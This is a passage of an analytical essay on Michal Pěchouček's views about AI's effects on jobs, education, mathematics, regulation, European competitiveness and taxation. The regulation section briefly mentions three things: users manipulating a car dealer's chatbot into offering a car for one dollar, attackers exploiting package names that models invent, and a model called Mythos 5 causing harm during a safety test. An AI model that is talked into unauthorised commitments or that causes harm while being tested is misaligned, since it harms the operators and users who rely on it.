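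Pěchouček expects people to keep working as coaches and supervisors of AI, because removing the last bit of human supervision from making a car or a program costs so much that it is almost pointless. He calls this the last mile of automation. He says a job will go to a person who can work with AI, not to the AI itself. His argument is plausible because self-driving cars came late for the same reason, as the rare situations left at the end can take as much engineering as everything before them.

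But the argument implies only that companies will still need some people, and gives little indication of how many. If ten programmers with AI can do what a hundred did without it, the company still needs programmers, but ninety of them lose their jobs unless customers want ten times as much software. In 2021 Pěchouček hoped to make each security analyst a hundred times more effective. In the AutoSAP interview he also predicted more "black factories", which are kept dark because robots do not need to see, and wanted Czechia and Germany to lead the world in them together. Such factories may still have human supervisors, but probably not many.

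The last mile also gets cheaper as AI improves, whereas a supervisor's salary does not. Pěchouček's forecast would be refuted if companies found customers and insurers for software that no person had checked. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but they gave the same odds for every occupation only by 2116. The two questions are nearly the same, so the 69-year gap mostly shows how unsure the experts were. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than the one in the previous year's survey. Still, their answers leave Pěchouček's supervisors much longer than the five years in which he expects big changes.

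He complained to Flow that politicians were ignoring all this. The Czech labour minister has since announced a group that will track AI's effects on jobs in each industry and prepare scenarios, as the prg.ai association reported in *prg.ai newsletter #61* in June 2026.

### What a university should still teach

At CTU, Pěchouček has to act on his own forecasts. In a Vogue interview that CTU posted in May, he said the school must change how it teaches programming at once, because programmers now work with AI agents and models. He said students should learn how people will program in a year's time, but he didn't think anyone knew how to do this. In November he told Czech Radio (Český rozhlas) that students must still understand what an algorithm is, how complex it is and how much memory it needs, even though nobody writes the program by hand any more.

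This only works if students can learn the foundations without the practice that used to teach them. Many people learn how computer memory works by writing programs that run out of it. Students' learning also becomes harder to assess. He called the prospect of one AI writing an assignment and another checking it slightly dystopian. In that case, the mark doesn't measure what the student has learned. Universities could use oral exams or supervised work, but these take teachers' time.

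He nonetheless advises universities to be bold. He told Vogue that he strongly supports AI safety and regulation and would be cautious in other fields, but that universities are so conservative that failing to use AI is by far the greater danger for them. Ondřej Vaněk, whom he brought in to head AI at the university, said in an interview CTU posted in July that without AI the school would fade away. The rector also signed a petition last spring to restrict smartphones in schools, because they disturb children's attention and take time from creative activity. The two positions are consistent if adults choose their tools and children do not yet, but a first-year student who has never written a program unaided is somewhere in between.

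Mathematics is the hardest case because Pěchouček considers it the best protection against manipulation and also, according to Czech Radio's headline, a subject under "brutal attack" from AI. The attack is real. In September 2026, about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in roughly 88 hours, as Novinky.cz's *AI vyřešila matematickou záhadu za 88 hodin* (2026) reported. They then verified the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

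A declaration backed by the International Mathematical Union had already warned in June of faulty proofs, pressure from companies and a weaker role for human judgement, according to CDR.cz's *Technologické firmy míří s AI do matematiky* (2026). Lean largely deals with faulty proofs, at least when somebody has stated the problem correctly. It doesn't protect the role of human judgement, because a proof can be correct even if nobody understands it. Respekt's *OpenAI právě podnikla kobercový nálet na matematiku* warns that the world will start sinking into uncertainty if mathematicians no longer want to explore their field.

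Learning mathematics can still be a useful defence against manipulation, even when machines can do the mathematics, because a student who can follow a proof may be quicker to spot a bad argument. But Pěchouček has cited no study showing that mathematical training protects people from manipulation, and according to the Gen white paper he co-wrote, even the smartest and most educated people can fall for it.

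He is much more hopeful about research. In CTU's university magazine, *Pražská technika* (2025), he was certain that some teams would soon use AI to produce ten times as many results or cut projects from years to months, and that everybody else would gradually become less relevant. By May 2026 he was calling that year a turning point. According to *prg.ai newsletter #61*, his example in an address to the Learned Society of the Czech Republic was AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's AI system. Within two years it had produced structures for over 200 million proteins, far more than seven decades of laboratory work had. The comparison slightly overstates AI's achievement, because AlphaFold2 predicts structures, with varying confidence, while the scientists measured theirs, and it learned from their measurements.

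A tenfold rise in results will be difficult to verify. Pěchouček told Czech Television that AI would help in every phase of research, including writing articles, so the number of articles could rise tenfold without any gain in knowledge. The number of results that other laboratories can reproduce and use would be a better measure than the number of articles.

In the same interview he wanted human scientists to remain the leaders and decide which problems need solving, which applies his worry about autonomy to research. But scientists usually learn to recognize good problems through years of work on bad ones, and he expects AI to take over the reading, programming and failed experiments involved. This leaves open how the next generation of leaders will learn to decide.

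## Regulation, taxation and Europe's place in AI

Pěchouček's remedies for manipulation are mathematics and reading, which depend on individual effort. In his March 2023 interview with CXOTalk, he also wanted the internet itself to change, so that recommendation systems explain their choices and people keep their own personal data instead of leaving it in large companies' databases.

### Explanations and data wallets

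Pěchouček wanted to know why YouTube offers him particular videos, and what he had watched, skipped or posted that led to them. "There's no transparency. We should know," he said. An explanation would help viewers resist manipulation if they could act on it. Someone who learns that one video about a health scare led to twenty more can delete that video from their history. They may also stop taking the twenty as a sign that everybody is talking about the subject.

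The explanation also has to be true, which is hard to ensure because a modern recommender combines many signals, and "because you watched this" may be only a small part of the reason. One way to check is to remove that video from the person's history, run the system again and see whether the recommendation disappears. Doing this for every viewer takes a lot of computing power. Spammers would also learn from detailed explanations how to get their content promoted.

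The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in October 2022, already covered part of this. It requires platforms to describe the main criteria behind their recommendations, and the largest platforms must offer a version that doesn't rely on profiling the user. But a general description in the terms of service doesn't explain why a platform recommended a particular video. Rather than ask for a law, Pěchouček hoped for a new industry that would protect people from manipulation as antivirus companies protect them from malware. Gen would have been well placed to profit from it.

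His second proposal, aimed at data theft, was for people to hold their data in a digital wallet, which companies could check without keeping a copy. He called the big stores of private data that attract attackers "the wrong design of the Internet". A wine shop, for instance, needs to know only that a customer is an adult. The wallet could confirm this with a signature from the authority that issued the identity card, without revealing the customer's date of birth. A thief who broke into the shop's database would then find much less worth stealing. The EU adopted a similar idea in 2024, giving member states until about the end of 2026 to offer citizens a digital identity wallet.

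With wallets, thieves would have to attack people one at a time. This protects people only if each attack is costly, and Pěchouček himself argued in 2026 that attacks have become cheap. If millions of people use the same wallet software, a single flaw could expose them all.

A wallet would also do little against manipulation, because a video platform can record what people watch on it without asking them. Pěchouček accepted that the more a company knows about someone, the better it can personalise its service, but the more it narrows their choices. He said most people either ignored privacy and used Google or cared about it and used DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises not to track them. He wanted software that would let people balance privacy against personalisation depending on what they were searching for or where they were, and that would learn from their past choices. Such software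 has to observe its users closely, so it matters whether the records stay on their own devices, particularly for Avast's customers after Jumpshot.

### Rules for chatbots and phones

The Gen white paper that Pěchouček co-wrote with four others in 2024 contains a more definite legal position. Somol and colleagues argue that whoever operates an AI tool should be formally responsible for its output. Besides the Air Canada case, they cite one in which users persuaded a Chevrolet dealership's chatbot to offer a new car for one dollar. They concede that the right ethical answer may differ between the two cases, because the Air Canada customer did nothing wrong by believing the airline, while the dealership's customers had set out to trick the chatbot.

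Their rule makes sense because the operator decides where to use a chatbot and can limit what it may promise. It works less well for errors that only the model's developer can fix. The paper describes models that recommend software packages that don't exist. An attacker can then publish a malicious package under the invented name for someone to install. A small company can check the names but can't retrain the model. Under a strict version of the rule, Britain's AI Security Institute would be responsible for the harm Mythos 5 did during its test, rather than Anthropic, which built the model.

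Somol and colleagues write that developers put speed ahead of the question of who owned their training data and may have infringed creators' copyright. They expect the law to become clearer with time but propose no system of consent or payment. They judge that no available safeguard protects as well as intended, although developers filter both users' requests and the models' answers. They also ask how far society should regulate training data and outputs, but leave the question open.

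They also want to rebuild the internet's foundations so that people can tell whom they are dealing with, and they point out that hiding one's identity looks suspicious in the physical world. This is in tension with Pěchouček's wish in 2019 for more anonymity online. His wallet might reconcile the two, because it could let people prove one fact about themselves without revealing who they are.

He has backed at least one direct restriction by supporting the petition to limit smartphones in schools. He told E15, in the interview that the Czech Technical University posted, that phones distract children and make teachers less effective. In 2023 he had objected to a filter that would choose news for adults, but schoolchildren already live under adults' rules, and teachers can easily spot a phone. The restriction would not change the recommendations children see after school.

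### The EU AI Act and the call for a pause

Pěchouček has made no known public statement on the EU AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk. He supports AI regulation in general, but that does not mean he supports this law.

Some of the Act relates directly to his concerns. It forbids AI that uses deceptive or manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm. The ban would probably not cover a recommender that only keeps people watching late into the night. The Act also has rules on AI-generated media. Louda (2026), in *Ode dneška vstupují v platnost nové regulace umělé inteligence*, explained that providers of new systems have had to mark their output in machine-readable form since 2 August, and providers of older systems since 2 December. These marks identify artificial media, whereas Pěchouček's proposal to Forbes in 2023 was to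 verify genuine media. Fraudsters can avoid the marks by using tools that leave them out.

Also on 2 December, the EU banned systems intended to make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, as well as systems that can foreseeably be used for this and lack adequate safeguards. The ban addresses by far the most common kind of deepfake video in the Gen paper's figures.

According to the European Commission's guide to the AI Act, *Umělá inteligence* (Evropská komise, 2023), most AI systems pose little or no risk. The heaviest duties fall on high-risk uses, for example in hiring, education and health care. Dolejš (2026), in *AI Act vstupuje do další fáze*, reported that the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. But the EU had amended it in July, and the Ukrainian business site Економічна правда, in *Щось пішло не так. Перше у світі регулювання штучного інтелекту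 відтерміновують*, gives December 2027 as the new date for the high-risk rules. Sedlák, in *Česko v Bruselu vyjednalo odklad kritizované regulace umělé inteligence*, credits the delay largely to Czech negotiators.

Radim Polčák, a vice-rector of Masaryk University in Brno, said in e15's *Na nástup umělé inteligence nejsme připraveni, říká prorektor Masarykovy univerzity Polčák* (July 2026) that the Act had taken effect too early and that the EU was amending it before it applied. The delay seems unfair to companies that prepared on time, since those that waited saved money. Polčák still saw an advantage in a European law, because nobody would negotiate with Czechia over a purely Czech one. He expected the big technology companies to adapt, with plenty of exceptions.

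Czechia is late in passing the national law it needs under the AI Act. The Act applies directly, but each country needs its own law on supervision and penalties, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a guide by the Czech telecommunications regulator, ČTÚ. Member states had to name their supervisors by August 2025. The Czech government approved its bill on 9 November 2026 and sent it to parliament. Domácí Politika's *Dozor nad AI dostane ČTÚ. Unijní termín Česko minulo před rokem* (2026) puts the cost of the bill at more than 207 million crowns by 2028, with at least 24 posts at the regulator.

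On the same day it created a council for AI, chaired by the prime minister. Its members include Pěchouček, who had complained in May that politicians were ignoring the effects of AI. Brejlová reported in *Česko má Radu pro umělou inteligenci, členy jsou Pěchouček nebo Rehák* that the members are unpaid and can take suggestions straight to ministers or the prime minister.

His view of a pause in AI development is equally unclear. In March 2023, shortly after his CXOTalk interview appeared, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He forecast that progress would be unstoppable, but he could expect it to continue and still want it to stop. CTU reported that he also complained to TV Noe that safety research is lagging behind, but both supporters of a pause and people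 who simply want more money for research say this.

### Why Europe lags

Pěchouček thinks Europe is falling behind the United States and China, but he does not regard excessive regulation as the main reason, according to Goldbergerová's summary of his May 2026 interview with Hrot. The summary does not include his own explanation.

The dates partly support him. Most of the AI Act's duties began in August 2026, when Europe was already behind, so they cannot have caused the gap. But older laws, such as the EU's data protection rules, could have contributed, and investors may have stayed away because they expected stricter rules.

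Hrot's headline also described AI as "not a nuclear bomb" and "not a race with one winner". This plausibly means that coming second in AI is still very valuable. Unlike a neighbour's bomb, a model built abroad can benefit a country's hospitals and factories.

Two weeks earlier he had told Czech Television, in the interview CTU translated, that every highly competitive place in AI has grown up around top science. If that is true, a country needs good science but may need other things too. He said Czechia already has such science, in which case something else must be holding it back.

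Europe may lack money and computing power. e15's *Startuje soutěž o evropské AI gigafactory. Vítězů bude až sedm* describes a European Commission contest, opened in July 2026, to build up to seven giant AI computing centres. One Czech bid proposes a centre in Prague. The Commission hopes that €10 billion of public money will attract at least €20 billion from investors, or just over €4 billion per centre if it chooses seven. Europe may also have too few people willing to start companies. *Zakladatelé místo zaměstnanců. Pěchouček mění ČVUT ve startupovou líheň* (Mareš, 2026) reports that Pěchouček plans to address this with a start-up incubator at CTU, modelled on one in Munich. The headline quotes him: "I believe in Europe".

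He also supports building a European language model, mainly for resilience. He told Czech Television that Europe needs key technologies at home, and he praised a project in which Jan Hajič, a Czech professor, leads more than 20 research institutions. Such a model has to be good enough, though not necessarily the best in the world, to be useful if foreign suppliers raise their prices or cut Europe off. Europe also needs enough chips to run it.

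In the same interview he predicted that useful AI would combine large and small language models in teams of specialised agents, a field CTU has worked in since 2000. Czech companies could then have a place in the market without building a giant model. But if they rented the large models from America, they would still depend on the suppliers he wants Europe to be able to do without.

### Taxing AI

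In the headline of the May 2026 Flow interview, Pěchouček said that taxing AI was unavoidable. In the Czech Technical University's summary, he asked more cautiously for a debate. He argues that AI displaces middle-class workers, the state loses the taxes on their wages, budgets come under severe strain, social harmony breaks down, and property loses much of its value.

The evidence for the first step is still mostly about young workers. To illustrate the second step, suppose a Czech programmer earns 100,000 crowns a month before tax and claims only the basic tax credit. At 2026 rates, the employer pays 33,800 crowns in social and health insurance on top of the salary. The programmer pays another 11,600 in insurance and, after the credit, 12,430 in income tax. Public budgets and health insurers receive a total of 57,830 crowns a month, or about 694,000 a year.

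If the company replaces the programmer with AI that costs 20,000 crowns a month, it saves 113,800 crowns. If all of this becomes profit, the state collects about 23,900 crowns in corporate tax at 21 percent, plus about 13,500 in dividend tax at 15 percent if the owners pay themselves the rest. The main objection to Pěchouček's second step is that the state thus recovers almost two thirds of what it lost. It is still about 20,400 crowns a month short, before it pays any unemployment benefit, and it recovers less if the company keeps the profit or moves it abroad. The shortfall largely disappears if the programmer soon finds a similar job, so the argument depends on many people staying out of work or settling for much lower pay.

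Czech budgets are particularly exposed to such a loss. Vilím, Malá and colleagues (2025) found in *Chytřejší daně*, a study of the Czech tax system, that in 2023 the country raised about 100 billion crowns more from labour and company profits than similar countries would have, and less from consumption and property. They put the underlying deficit for 2025 at about 168 billion crowns and expect an ageing population to worsen it. The third step in Pěchouček's argument is therefore believable even if AI displaces fewer people than he fears.

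The last two steps are much weaker. Whether strained budgets lead to social breakdown depends on what governments cut and whom they protect, and a tax on AI would help only if governments spent the money on people who had lost their work. House prices could fall without any breakdown, because people who lose well-paid jobs can't repay their mortgages. Prices could also hold up if those who profit from AI buy the houses. The warning is still politically shrewd, because most Czechs live in homes that they or their families own, and a threat to house prices gives them a reason to care about other people's jobs.

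A harder problem is deciding what to tax. Accounting software replaced clerks long before ChatGPT, and few people would call it AI. A tax on computing power would burden a hospital as much as a company that had just dismissed half its staff. A charge for each dismissed worker would spare new companies that never hired anyone. In a paper on AI and human capital, Valencik remarks that people often recommend taxing the work of robots without thinking through the consequences.

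A tax on using AI would also slow the adoption of AI, which Pěchouček wants to speed up in universities and factories. Companies could move the taxed work abroad, and a country as small as Czechia would find it hard to stop them. CTU's summary does not describe how the tax would be designed or address these objections.

João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles make a respectable case for a temporary robot tax in *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022). In their model of the American economy, the tax makes sense while workers too old to change occupation are still in the labour force, and the best rate is zero once they retire. The tax is meant to protect those workers' wages by slowing automation, so it would suit Pěchouček's concern for displaced people better than his concern for the budget.

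Vilím and colleagues propose a different remedy that doesn't require defining AI. They would lower taxes on employees and raise those on consumption and valuable property, mainly to help growth and people on low incomes. This would also make state revenue less dependent on wages, but the property tax would bring in less if Pěchouček is right about house prices.
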